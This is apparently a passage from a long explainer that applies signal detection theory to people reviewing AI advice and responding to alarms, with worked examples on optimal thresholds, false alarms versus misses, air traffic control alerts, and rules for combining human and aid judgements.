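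### What the rule assumes

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) lists the simplifying assumptions behind such calculations. The two distributions are bell curves with the same spread, cases are independent of one another, and the decision has two options. Each outcome is as bad for the operator as for the system as a whole, and how bad it is does not depend on what the aid indicated.

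The assumption about the operator's costs can fail for social reasons. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers could revise their answers after seeing recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. No worker was more accurate than the AI without help, and every worker improved with it. Workers improved less when their reliance on the AI was visible than when it was private, and about a quarter of those who would have beaten 85% in private failed to do so when visible. If workers have something to lose by being seen to follow an AI, a threshold that is sensible for them can be too strict for their employer.

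The consequences of a mistake often depend on the verdict as well. An airport screener who accepts a wrong "clear" lets a weapon through, while one who accepts a wrong "threat" wastes a few minutes on a search. A screener can therefore do better with a separate threshold for accepting each verdict than with a single threshold that averages over these differences.

The calculations above also assume that anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the answer right. With more than two possible answers, they may still get it wrong. Fok and Weld imagine people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose correct answers they can recognise perfectly. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, reaches 82% with the AI, and Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, reaches 55%. Both accept every correct answer from the AI and reject every wrong one, but Avery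 is right more often after rejecting the AI's answer. Rejecting wrong advice therefore helps Blake less, so when he is unsure about the AI's advice, he should be readier than Avery to accept it.

The value of p has to match the cases in question. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, who count only disagreements, the AI was right 77% of the time overall but in only about 62% of disagreements, because the cases it gets right are often ones that people get right too. For equal costs the best β is therefore about 0.62 for disagreements, against 0.30 for all advice. If h is the person's own accuracy and the two err independently, the rule for a disagreement on a two-choice task becomes

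best β = (1 − p) × h / [p × (1 − h)]

The optimal β is 1 when the person and the AI are equally accurate, which is why Berger and colleagues find that a neutral threshold is best in that case. In one of their datasets, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so β should be about 0.16. In another, on judging the sentiment of book reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people 88%, so β should be about 1.4. A person judging book reviews should therefore lean slightly against the AI's advice, even though it is usually right. These values are rough because people and the AI make some of the same errors.

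### When review beats the AI alone

Many organisations could let the AI decide without a person, so they need to know whether a reviewer improves its answers. On a two-choice task, a reviewer gains a right answer for each piece of wrong advice caught and loses one for each piece of correct advice thrown away. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

p × (1 − correct-acceptance rate) < (1 − p) × (1 − wrong-acceptance rate)

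The condition is often easier to apply as a ratio. The reviewer's rejection rate for wrong advice, divided by the rejection rate for correct advice, must exceed the odds that the AI is right. Ana rejects 50% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice, a ratio of 5, so her review improves the results of any AI that is less than 83% accurate and worsens those of a more accurate one. Chloe's ratio is 14, so she can improve the results of an AI that is up to about 93% accurate. Ben's ratio is 1, so his review helps only if the AI is wrong more often than right.

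For a reviewer with a d' of 1.28 and equal costs, a better AI quickly removes the benefit, as this illustration shows:

| AI alone | What the best reviewer accepts (correct / wrong advice) | Accuracy with the best reviewer | Accuracy if Ana keeps to 90% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% / 67% | 83.2% | 82% |
| 90% | 99% / 86% | 90.6% | 86% |
| 95% | 99.8% / 95% | 95.1% | 88% |

When the AI is 95% accurate, the best reviewer with the same sensitivity improves accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. In 10,000 cases, this reviewer rejects about 24 of the 500 wrong pieces of advice and about 16 of the 9,500 correct ones. That is only 0.4% of the advice, and final accuracy cannot differ from the AI's by more than the share of advice rejected. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) notes that accuracy converges on the AI's own as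 acceptance approaches 100%.

If Ana keeps her old habits, she rejects 250 wrong pieces of advice and 950 correct ones. People may well adjust too little. Meyer and Kuchar summarise decades of experiments, including studies of factory inspection and dental X-ray reading, in which people moved their thresholds less than the base rates and payoffs required. Engineering psychologists call this "sluggish beta".

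One explanation is that people near the best threshold have little to gain by moving. With the 80%-accurate AI, the best threshold would give Ana only 12 more right answers in 1,000 cases, and she might never notice the difference. Bohil and Maddox tested this "flat-maxima" idea in *Category discriminability, base-rate, and payoff effects in perceptual categorization*. They found that people came closer to the best threshold when a poor one hurt their results more. People also came closer when the base rate varied than when the payoffs did. Both findings give some reason to hope that Ana will adjust, since the change in her AI works like a change in base rate and now lowers her accuracy by 7 points. But she can learn to adjust only if someone tells her which of her rejections were mistakes.

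Studies of people working with AI broadly fit the condition. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations brought gains where the AI did not outperform the people. Because the review compared many tasks and designs, it cannot show that poorly placed thresholds caused the losses, though one would expect such losses from the arithmetic.

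When the person is more accurate than the AI, doing better than the AI is too low a standard. Guo and colleagues use the accuracy of the better of the two alone as the baseline, and the accuracy of the best achievable choice between their answers as the benchmark. If Ana would be less accurate than the AI on her own, the baseline in her original case is 80% and the benchmark is 83.2%, so at 82% she achieves a little over 60% of the possible gain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models when a person does worse with an AI than without one. In this model, a weak AI lowers performance if more than half of its information overlaps with what the person already knows, because the person misuses the repeated information. Below that level of overlap, even a weak AI helps.

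### Oversight of more accurate systems

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations introduce AI to overcome human error and then appoint the same fallible humans to supervise it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or improving the quality of decisions. By that definition, an organisation must compare the reviewed decisions with the AI's own to show that its oversight is effective.

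How much a reviewer changes is a poor substitute for that comparison. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's causal share in a decision as the fraction of uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the automated verdict is known. They find that this share is often low even when the person keeps major functions, and call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading.

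However, a higher share is not always better. With the 95%-accurate AI, if the two answers are equally common and the reviewer rejects both verdicts equally often, the best reviewer's share is about 4%. Ana's is about 53%, but she lowers accuracy by 7 points. In the two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, participants who were poor at the task also relied too little on a much better system and took a larger share than was optimal.

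A reviewer of a more accurate AI must therefore either reject much less of its advice or become much better at recognising errors. If the AI is 95% accurate, a reviewer who sets the best threshold for rejecting advice adds about 1 percentage point of accuracy with a d' of 2 and about 2.9 points with a d' of 3. The second gain is close to what a reviewer with a d' of 1.28 adds, also at the best threshold, if the AI is 80% accurate.

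Even accurate systems may need review, because rare errors may be very damaging. Suppose again that accepting wrong advice does ten times the damage of rejecting correct advice, now with the 95%-accurate AI. In 1,000 cases, accepting everything does 500 units of damage. Ana rejects 95 correct pieces of advice and accepts 25 wrong ones, which does 345 units of damage. The minimum possible with her sensitivity is 343. The habits that cut her accuracy to 88% are therefore almost ideal here, and they reduce the damage by nearly a third. The condition for useful review can account for damage if each side is multiplied by the damage done by the corresponding kind of error. At a ratio of ten to one, Ana's review reduces the total damage for any AI up to about 98% accuracy.

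The table also holds d' fixed, but a better AI may make errors that are easier or harder to spot. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that solves mazes. Finding a path takes a long search, but if the AI draws its path, a person can quickly see whether it runs through a wall. A reviewer can then have a very high d' and be useful however rare the errors are. On other tasks, such as predicting whether an offender will be rearrested, nobody can check the answer in advance, and an AI may be wrong for reasons that look credible. If improvements to the AI remove the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will look plausible and the reviewer's d' will fall. An organisation that measured its reviewers' sensitivity with an older model should therefore measure it again with the new one.

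## How do false alarms and missed events change the response to a warning?

A warning system's alarm is advice to act, and its silence implies that nothing needs attention. Its errors can therefore be false alarms or misses. Two systems that are right equally often can lead people to behave quite differently, depending on which error is more common.

An alarm's designer chooses its threshold, but operators rarely know that threshold or the alarm's sensitivity. They learn from experience how often something is really wrong when the alarm sounds, which is the alarm's predictive value.

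### Why alarms for rare events are mostly false

Suppose, as an illustration, that a monitor checks 10,000 readings from pumps, and that 1% of the readings (the base rate) come from a pump that is about to fail. The monitor has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which gives it a d' of 3.29. It sounds for 95 of the 100 failing readings and for 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms are true. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

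predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) / [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

= 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 16%

The alarm raises the probability of a failure from 1% to 16%, but about five alarms in six are false because healthy readings outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1. Silence from the same monitor is almost always correct, with only 5 failures among the 9,410 silent readings.

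At a base rate of 50%, 95% of this monitor's alarms would be true, compared with 68% at a base rate of 10% and 2% at 0.1%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that this percentage, the predictive value, is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Laboratory studies often include an event in about half of the trials, so the alarms their participants see are true far more often than alarms from the same devices would be in a power plant or a cockpit.

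Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that designers typically set a low alert threshold, knowingly accepting more false alarms, because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The table shows how a lower threshold affects the pump monitor if its sensitivity stays the same.

| Alarm's criterion (c) | Failures detected (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
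|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 74 | 40 | 65% |
| +0.5 | 87 | 158 | 36% |
| 0 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| −0.5 | 98 | 1,248 | 7% |
| −1.0 | 99.6 | 2,569 | 4% |

Moving the criterion from 0 to −0.5 adds more than 200 false alarms for each additional failure detected. That can still be worthwhile. By the rule for the best β, a criterion of −1.0 is optimal for this monitor if a miss is about 2,700 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio the designer of a collision warning might accept.

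However, the calculation assumes that the operator responds to every alarm. If the operator of the most cautious monitor ignores 30% of its alarms, whether true or false, only 70 failures are dealt with, compared with 74 for an operator who always responds to the strictest monitor. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods's model implies that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only if the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

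### Compliance and reliance on silence

How much the operator ignores is therefore an empirical question with two parts. Meyer distinguishes compliance from reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting as an alarm demands when it sounds. Reliance here means taking no action because the alarm has not sounded, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name. A pilot complies by looking for other traffic as soon as a warning sounds, and relies on silence by attending to the controls and leaving the traffic display alone until one does.

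False alarms reduce the share of alarms that are true, which weakens the case for complying with an alarm. If an operator uses the alarm sensibly, more false alarms should mainly lead to slower or fewer responses when it sounds. Misses reduce the share of silent periods that are safe, so there is less reason to rely on silence. More misses should mainly lead the operator to check more when the alarm is silent, at the expense of other tasks.

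If false alarms reduce only compliance with warnings, designers face a fairly simple trade-off. A low threshold causes more false alarms, which reduces compliance somewhat, but it also misses fewer events, so operators can rely more on silence and give their attention to other work. If false alarms also reduce reliance on silence, a low threshold has less benefit than this trade-off suggests.

### Testing the two kinds of error

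The cleanest comparison comes from *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006). In this study, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials each student completed. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, after which the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had responded correctly.

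One group had no aid, and another had an aid that announced every failure and gave no false alarms. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the miss-prone aid announced only 8 of the failures and gave no false alarms. These two aids had the same sensitivity and differed only in their thresholds. The experimenters told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

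| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silent trials that were safe | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Response time to announced failures | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students' sensitivity to failures (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

(The time in the "no aid" column is for the corresponding trials, which had no announcement.)

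Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid, so the misses did not reduce their compliance. But they caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, which they could only have done by watching the gauge, and their joystick control was worse.

False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as students with the perfect aid, and they followed only 35% of the false ones. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were checking the gauge before responding.

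But false alarms also seemed to make users rely less on the aid's silence. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet their average joystick error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and 98 and 131 for the other two groups. The difference between the false-alarm and miss-prone groups was not statistically significant, but the false-alarm group did significantly worse than the perfect-aid group. It was also significantly worse at detecting failures than students who had no aid.

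Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may damage trust in the whole system. Frequent alarms may also disrupt the other task by grabbing attention. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. This last explanation deserves weight because the aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so even a student who fully trusted its silence would have had good reason to look early. However, Dixon and colleagues object that the early looks did not make decisions any faster. They also accept that their data cannot rule out a single kind of trust behind both responses.

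Two earlier experiments support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Dixon and colleagues describe a study by Dixon and Wickens in which pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored four gauges with the help of an auditory alert. More misses affected only how much pilots relied on the alert's silence, while more false alarms appeared to affect both that reliance and their response to alerts. However, the pilots encountered only two or three errors of the more common kind, and the measures of their other tasks were too crude to be conclusive. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues added eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). Frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, an effect the simple theory predicts only for misses.

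### When more false alarms helped

Wickens and Colcombe found something close to the opposite. Their student pilots did a tracking task that represented flying while a display showed a new aircraft every ten seconds. An alarm helped them identify the aircraft that would pass within three miles, which about half did. In one experiment, with 12 pilots, the alarm produced as many false alarms as misses. In another, with 12 different pilots, it produced four false alarms for every miss. The alarm's sensitivity was similar in both, with a d' of 1.33 and 1.54.

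The pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm did better at both tasks. Their d' for conflicts was 3.38, against 1.89 with the balanced alarm, and their average tracking error was 245, against 274. The smaller tracking error fits the theory well, since pilots don't have to keep watching the traffic display when the alarm rarely misses. Compliance was slightly worse, as pilots responded about a second later when the tracking task was easy, though not overall.

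Wickens and Colcombe say they cannot fully explain the large gain in sensitivity. Later responses may have helped, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft approach each other. Differences between the two groups of pilots may also have contributed, since no pilot used both alarms.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. The false-alarm-prone aid of Dixon and colleagues sounded on 80% of safe trials, and 44% of its alarms were false. Wickens and Colcombe's alarm sounded on about 40% of safe trials, and about 30% of its alarms were false. In exchange for the false alarms, their pilots also had fewer misses than with the balanced alarm, whereas the most natural comparison for the students in the other study is with users of a perfect aid. A moderately low threshold may therefore be better than a neutral one, even if a very low threshold is worse than no alarm.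 Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems for rare events, where well under half of alarms may be true.

Frequent interruptions can make spoken alarms less useful. With the balanced alarm, pilots detected conflicts much better when the alert was spoken than when it lit up the edge of the display (a d' of 2.14 against 1.37), and their tracking was no worse. With the false-alarm-prone alarm, which went off more often, speech improved detection only slightly and may have made tracking slightly worse.

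### The cry-wolf effect

Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the "cry-wolf effect". An operator who can check an alarm should demand more evidence before responding when fewer alarms are true, so the effect can be reasonable, although the term suggests a human failing.

An operator who cannot check alarms has a simpler decision. The neutral pump monitor gives 495 false alarms for every 95 true ones. Responding to all of them is best if a missed failure is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary response, and responding to none is best if it is less bad than that. Responding to a random share of them is never better than the better of these two policies. Yet people sometimes match their response rate to the approximate share of alarms that are true, here 16%, which is called probability matching. If an unnecessary response does one unit of damage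 and a missed failure does ten, an operator who responds to a random 16% of alarms incurs 927 units of damage, compared with 545 for one who responds to all of them.

A response rate close to the alarm's reliability does not prove that people are matching. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true, and the students acted on about 67% of its alarms. But they acted on 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, a d' of roughly 1.9, which random responding could not produce. A harmful cry-wolf effect would show up as fewer responses to true alarms or a dangerous delay in responding to them.

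People can also err by trusting an alarm too much. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, gave students a visual detection task with a warning indicator whose validity varied. The students partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. They had particular trouble ignoring worthless warnings that were part of the same display as the information they had to judge.

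### Evidence from air traffic control

Air traffic controllers are a good test of whether false alerts lead to neglect outside the laboratory because they work with real alarms for years. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. The alerts warned controllers that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with the highest rates of false alerts did not ignore more of the true alerts or respond to them later, and those facilities did not have more cases in which aircraft came too close.

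The controllers probably tolerated the false alarms because they were watching the traffic themselves, and they often acted before the alert sounded. This also makes a lack of response hard to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the safety alerts in its data, but many of the alerts were very brief. A controller who has already turned an aircraft, or who sees an alert vanish, has no need to respond. The finding about conflict alerts is therefore good evidence that skilled people with their own view of the situation can tolerate many false alarms, but much weaker evidence about operators who depend on the alarm to know that anything is wrong. The conflict-alert comparison also covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a small effect.

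In a more extreme case from West Africa, three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts in one region's upper airspace between January and November 2023 (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*). These alerts are a last defence against collision. Only two were valid, so 99.4% were false.

In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed a false alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alarms because there were so many. Nineteen reported a higher workload and ten reported poorer awareness of the traffic. None of the alerts led to an incident, and Diack and colleagues suggest that other, more accurate alerts helped controllers anticipate conflicts. But there were only two valid alerts in eleven months, too few to show how the seven who inhibit alarms would respond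 to a real emergency. Other controllers may also inhibit alarms but have been reluctant to admit it in the survey.

The remedy for the false alerts depends on their causes. In 258 cases, the system had misaligned radar data and the aircraft's own position broadcasts, typically treating one aircraft as two. Raising the threshold would reduce these alerts but risk missing real conflicts. Correcting the alignment would remove over 80% of the false alerts without that risk, because it would improve the detector's sensitivity. Even then, only two of the remaining 57 alerts would be valid.

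### Alarms that report how likely the danger is

A designer can also keep the low threshold but use a likelihood alarm, which has at least two thresholds and gives a stronger message when the evidence is stronger. Suppose the pump monitor displays "danger" above a criterion of +1.0 and "caution" between 0 and +1.0. About 65% of the 114 "danger" messages are true, but only 4% of the 476 "caution" messages are. An ordinary alarm would make the same sound for all 590.

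In principle, this extra information cannot hurt, since anyone who ignores it still has an ordinary alarm. The experimental results are less encouraging. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 study by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in which likelihood alarms improved responses to the alarm when a tracking task was difficult, but did not improve the tracking itself. They also cite a 2002 study by St. John and Manes in which such alarms made a visual search more accurate, though participants had no other task.

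Wickens and Colcombe tested a two-level alarm against one that added a middle level for aircraft predicted to pass at three or four miles. They found no general benefit. With the balanced alarm, average tracking error was slightly higher with the extra level (282 against 265), and with the false-alarm-prone alarm, detection was worse with the extra level when tracking was difficult. However, the middle message was not very informative, because about half of the aircraft that triggered it were real conflicts, as were about half of all aircraft. Pilots could learn from it that the case was hard, but almost nothing about whether the aircraft was a real conflict, and they had to look away from the tracking task to find out.

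Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested the two-message and likelihood formats on simulated subway baggage checks and obtained 18 valid datasets from graduate students. Each student judged 100 images with each format, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. The automated aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. The two-message format displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and the likelihood format added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases.

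The formats did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90%, students did better with two messages than with four. Their average d' with four was 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. This is surprising because, by Zhou's design figures, the extra messages ("Warning" and "Possible safe") covered only 16 images in 100 but six of the aid's ten errors. A student who followed the aid on the other 84 images and judged those 16 correctly would have been right 96% of the time.

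With six students at each level, a few people's habits could account for the result. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which biases the comparisons with the aid alone in the students' favour. The study is too small to justify rejecting likelihood alarms, but it is a reason to test them before installing them. Recording responses to each message separately in such a test would show whether people look harder at the uncertain cases or become more hesitant about all of them.

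## How should a person combine an aid's verdict with their own evidence?

A person who receives a warning usually has some evidence of their own. In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, now the standard account of how to combine the two. An airport screener who follows it requires less evidence for a search after the AI's verdict is "threat" and more after it is "clear".

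### A threshold for each verdict

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formulas for the best possible user of this kind. Suppose a screener has an unaided sensitivity of 1 and uses an aid with a sensitivity of 3 and a neutral threshold. Dangerous and harmless bags are equally common, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The screener alone is right 69% of the time. The aid alone is right 93.3% of the time, with a hit rate of 93.3% and a false alarm rate of 6.7%.

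The first step is to find how likely a weapon is once the aid has given its verdict, which depends on the verdict's predictive value. After "threat", the probability is 93.3%. The best β is the odds that the bag is harmless, and dividing ln β by the screener's own d' gives the threshold on the evidence axis:

best β after "threat" = 0.0668 / 0.9332 = 0.0716

best c after "threat" = ln(0.0716) / 1 = −2.64

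After "clear", the probability of a weapon is 6.7%, so the best β is 14 and the best c is +2.64.

The second step is to work out how often this screener searches. With a threshold of c, the screener searches a share Φ(d'/2 − c) of dangerous bags and Φ(−d'/2 − c) of harmless ones. (Φ reverses z: it turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of cases below it.) The aid displays "threat" for 93.3% of dangerous bags and "clear" for the rest, so the aided hit rate is a mixture of two rates, one for the aid's right verdicts and one for its wrong ones. The aided false alarm rate is a similar mixture over the harmless bags:

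aided hit rate = Φ(0.5 + 2.64) × 0.9332 + Φ(0.5 − 2.64) × 0.0668 = 0.9335

aided false alarm rate = Φ(−0.5 + 2.64) × 0.0668 + Φ(−0.5 − 2.64) × 0.9332 = 0.0665

These rates give an aided sensitivity of 3.00, which exceeds the aid's own only in the third decimal place.

The base rate and how bad each kind of error is set the starting value of ln β, and the aid's verdict moves it up or down. Meyer and Kuchar note that the best distance between the two thresholds, measured in ln β, depends only on the quality of the aid. In the illustration, each verdict moves ln β by 2.64. If only 1% of bags contained a weapon, the best ln β would be 4.60 for an unaided screener, 1.96 after "threat" and 7.23 after "clear". Even after "threat", the screener should want fairly strong evidence, because most alarms for rare events are false. If a missed weapon were also 99 times as bad as a needless search, that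 would offset the low base rate, and the starting value would be 0.

An alert and silence can move the person's threshold by different amounts. Meyer and Kuchar describe a case where the person and the aid both have a d' of 1, a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, and the aid has a slightly liberal threshold. The person's best c is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and +0.31 after silence. Silence moves the threshold further because when an aid alerts readily, its silence is stronger evidence than its alerts.

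### Recognising the aid's mistakes

The model also connects sensitivity to the state of the world with sensitivity to the quality of advice. Suppose the aid has displayed "threat", so that accepting the verdict means searching the bag. If the verdict is correct, the bag contains a weapon, and the screener accepts with probability Φ(d'/2 − c). If the verdict is wrong, the bag is harmless, and the screener accepts with probability Φ(−d'/2 − c). Subtracting the z-values gives

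sensitivity to the quality of the advice = (d'/2 − c) − (−d'/2 − c) = d'

The threshold cancels out, and the same calculation for "clear" gives the same result. So if the screener's only ground for doubting a verdict is their own reading of the image, and that reading is independent of the aid's given what is in the bag, they can tell correct verdicts from wrong ones exactly as well as they can tell weapons from hairdryers without the aid. Under these conditions, a screener who is poor at the task will also be poor at catching the AI's errors.

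A person whose sensitivity to the quality of advice is lower than their unaided sensitivity may not be using all of their own evidence. For example, suppose a screener with an unaided d' of 1 settles every disagreement with the aid by flipping a coin. Among bags marked "threat", they would search 85% of the dangerous ones and 65% of the harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity to the quality of the advice of only 0.62. They would also appear to have a liberal criterion after "threat" and a conservative one after "clear". As Bartlett and McCarley point out, any strategy that leads a person to agree with the aid produces this difference in criterion, so the difference alone does not show that people follow the contingent criterion model.

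The equality applies to each verdict separately, and it can fail by a wide margin when the verdicts are pooled. Suppose that 1% of bags contain weapons and a screener with the same aid never searches a bag, thereby accepting every "clear" and rejecting every "threat". Almost all correct verdicts are "clear" and almost all wrong ones are "threat", so the screener accepts 99% of correct advice and 1% of wrong advice. The pooled d' is 4.65, although the screener looks at no images and finds no weapons. Researchers should therefore calculate d' for each verdict when an aid's two verdicts differ greatly in predictive value.

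A person can beat the benchmark by using evidence about the aid as well as the bag, and the most useful evidence about the aid is knowledge of where it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all bags are dangerous, a fifth are cluttered, and the aid is right on 98% of tidy bags but only 73% of cluttered ones, which makes its overall accuracy 93%. A screener with a d' of 1 who knows only the overall figure can achieve a net gain of about 3 or 4 correct decisions per 10,000 bags by overruling the aid. A screener who also knows that the aid does worse on cluttered bags can accept nearly every verdict on tidy bags and use a much less extreme threshold on cluttered ones. This screener catches about 168 of the aid's errors and rejects about 99 correct verdicts, a net gain of 69. Over all bags, the screener's sensitivity to the quality of the advice rises from 1.0 to 1.6, even though they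 are no better at judging the bags themselves.

According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a person can make the best use of an AI only if they know how reliable the AI is, how good they are themselves, when the two tend to disagree, and when each is more likely to be right. Few people in real settings know all of this.

The aid can also change how carefully a person examines the evidence. Meyer and Kuchar describe a study by Papastavrou and Lehto whose data suggested that people may be more sensitive when an alert is present, perhaps because they examine the case more closely. But in a 1974 experiment by Ingleby, participants who used a visual cue to help detect a sound seemed to pay less attention to the sound when the cue was highly valid, even though the sound alone was still the better evidence. Testing people without the aid may therefore underestimate or overestimate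 how well they detect signals when using it.

### Other rules for combining two judgements

The contingent criterion is the best rule for a person who receives only a verdict. If the aid displayed the strength of its evidence instead, the person could add the two readings together. With equal weights, the distance between the averages for dangerous and harmless bags becomes the sum of the two sensitivities. The spread grows only by a factor of √2, because independent errors partly cancel. This rule is uniform weighting:

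aided d' = (d'₁ + d'₂) / √2

It gives a poor judge as much say as a good one. Optimal weighting gives each reading a weight in proportion to its sensitivity, which raises the result to

aided d' = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

If the person's and the aid's readings are independent, no rule does better than weighting each reading in proportion to its source's sensitivity (d'). A plain average does as well only when the person and the aid are equally sensitive. If the weaker one's d' is less than about 41% of the stronger's, averaging is worse than leaving the decision to the stronger.

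Bartlett and McCarley compare these rules with several simpler ones. Under "best decides", the person works out which party is more sensitive and always uses that party's answer. Under the coin-flip rule, the person accepts the answer when both parties agree and chooses at random when they disagree. Under probability matching, the person follows the aid with a probability equal to its accuracy and otherwise relies on their own judgement. A safety engineer might prefer a rule that calls for a search whenever either party reports a threat.

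The table shows the results of applying each rule to the screener with a d' of 1, first with an aid whose d' is 3 and then with one whose d' is 1. The calculations assume that dangerous and harmless bags are equally common, that the screener and the aid each use a neutral threshold when working alone, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Aided d' (aid's d' = 3) | Share of bags judged correctly (aid's d' = 3) | Aided d' (aid's d' = 1) |
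|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.16 | 94.3% | 1.41 |
| Best contingent criterion | 3.00 | 93.3% | 1.30 |
| Best decides | 3.00 | 93.3% | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 2.83 | 92.1% | 1.41 |
| Probability matching | 2.77 | 91.7% | 1.00 |
| Search if either reports a threat | 2.41 | 81.2% | 1.25 |
| Coin flip on disagreement | 1.77 | 81.2% | 1.00 |

With the stronger aid, only optimal weighting noticeably improves on the aid alone. The screener and the aid disagree on about a third of the bags, and the aid is right in 86% of those cases, so settling them by coin flip loses most of the aid's advantage. Searching a bag when either the screener or the aid reports a threat gives the same accuracy as the coin flip but a higher d', because its errors are mostly false alarms. That might suit an airport that cares much more about misses than false alarms.

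The ranking changes when the person and the aid are equally good. Deferring to one of them gains nothing, while the contingent criterion raises d' by 30%. It also slightly outperforms the rule of searching when either reports a threat, because a person who knows the aid's verdict before deciding can weigh the strength of their own evidence. Meyer and Kuchar cite a proof that deciding in this sequence, when done optimally, is never worse than combining two separate decisions.

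### Why a weak reviewer adds so little

The aid with a d' of 3 is right 14 times for every time it is wrong. To overrule it, the screener needs evidence at least 14 times as likely under the opposite answer as under the aid's. A screener with a d' of 1 rarely sees such evidence. In 10,000 bags, the aid makes 668 errors, and the ideal screener corrects about 11 of them but also overrules about 8 of the aid's 9,332 correct verdicts. The net gain is about 3 correct decisions.

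Optimal weighting would gain about 99 in the same 10,000 bags. The screener's sensitivity is unchanged, but the screener can now see which cases were close calls for the aid, and most of the aid's errors are among them. Reviewing a bare verdict therefore helps little, partly because the screener's sensitivity is limited and partly because the verdict leaves out how strong the aid's evidence was.

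Always accepting the aid's verdict would raise this screener's accuracy from 69% to 93%. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies have shown this kind of improvement over unaided people by offering advice from a more accurate AI. It asks why a person should be involved in such a decision at all when there are no ethical or legal reasons for it.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best aided sensitivity for many pairs of human and aid, adjusting the aid's own threshold each time to suit the pair. When the human's d' is 1, an aid with a d' of 0.5 raises it to about 1.08, an equal aid to 1.3, and an aid with a d' of 2 to about 2.06. They also found a formula that closely fits their results, with H for the human and A for the aid:

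best aided d' ≈ √(d'_H² + d'_A² − 0.3 × d'_H × d'_A)

Without its last term, this approximation is the formula for optimal weighting. The last term subtracts the sensitivity lost when the aid gives only a verdict and not the strength of its evidence. For sensitivities of 1 and 3, the approximation gives 3.02. It should not be used when the weaker party's d' is less than 30% of the stronger's, because it then gives a value below the stronger party's own d', which an ideal user could always match by relying on the stronger party alone.

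### When an aid or a reviewer does harm

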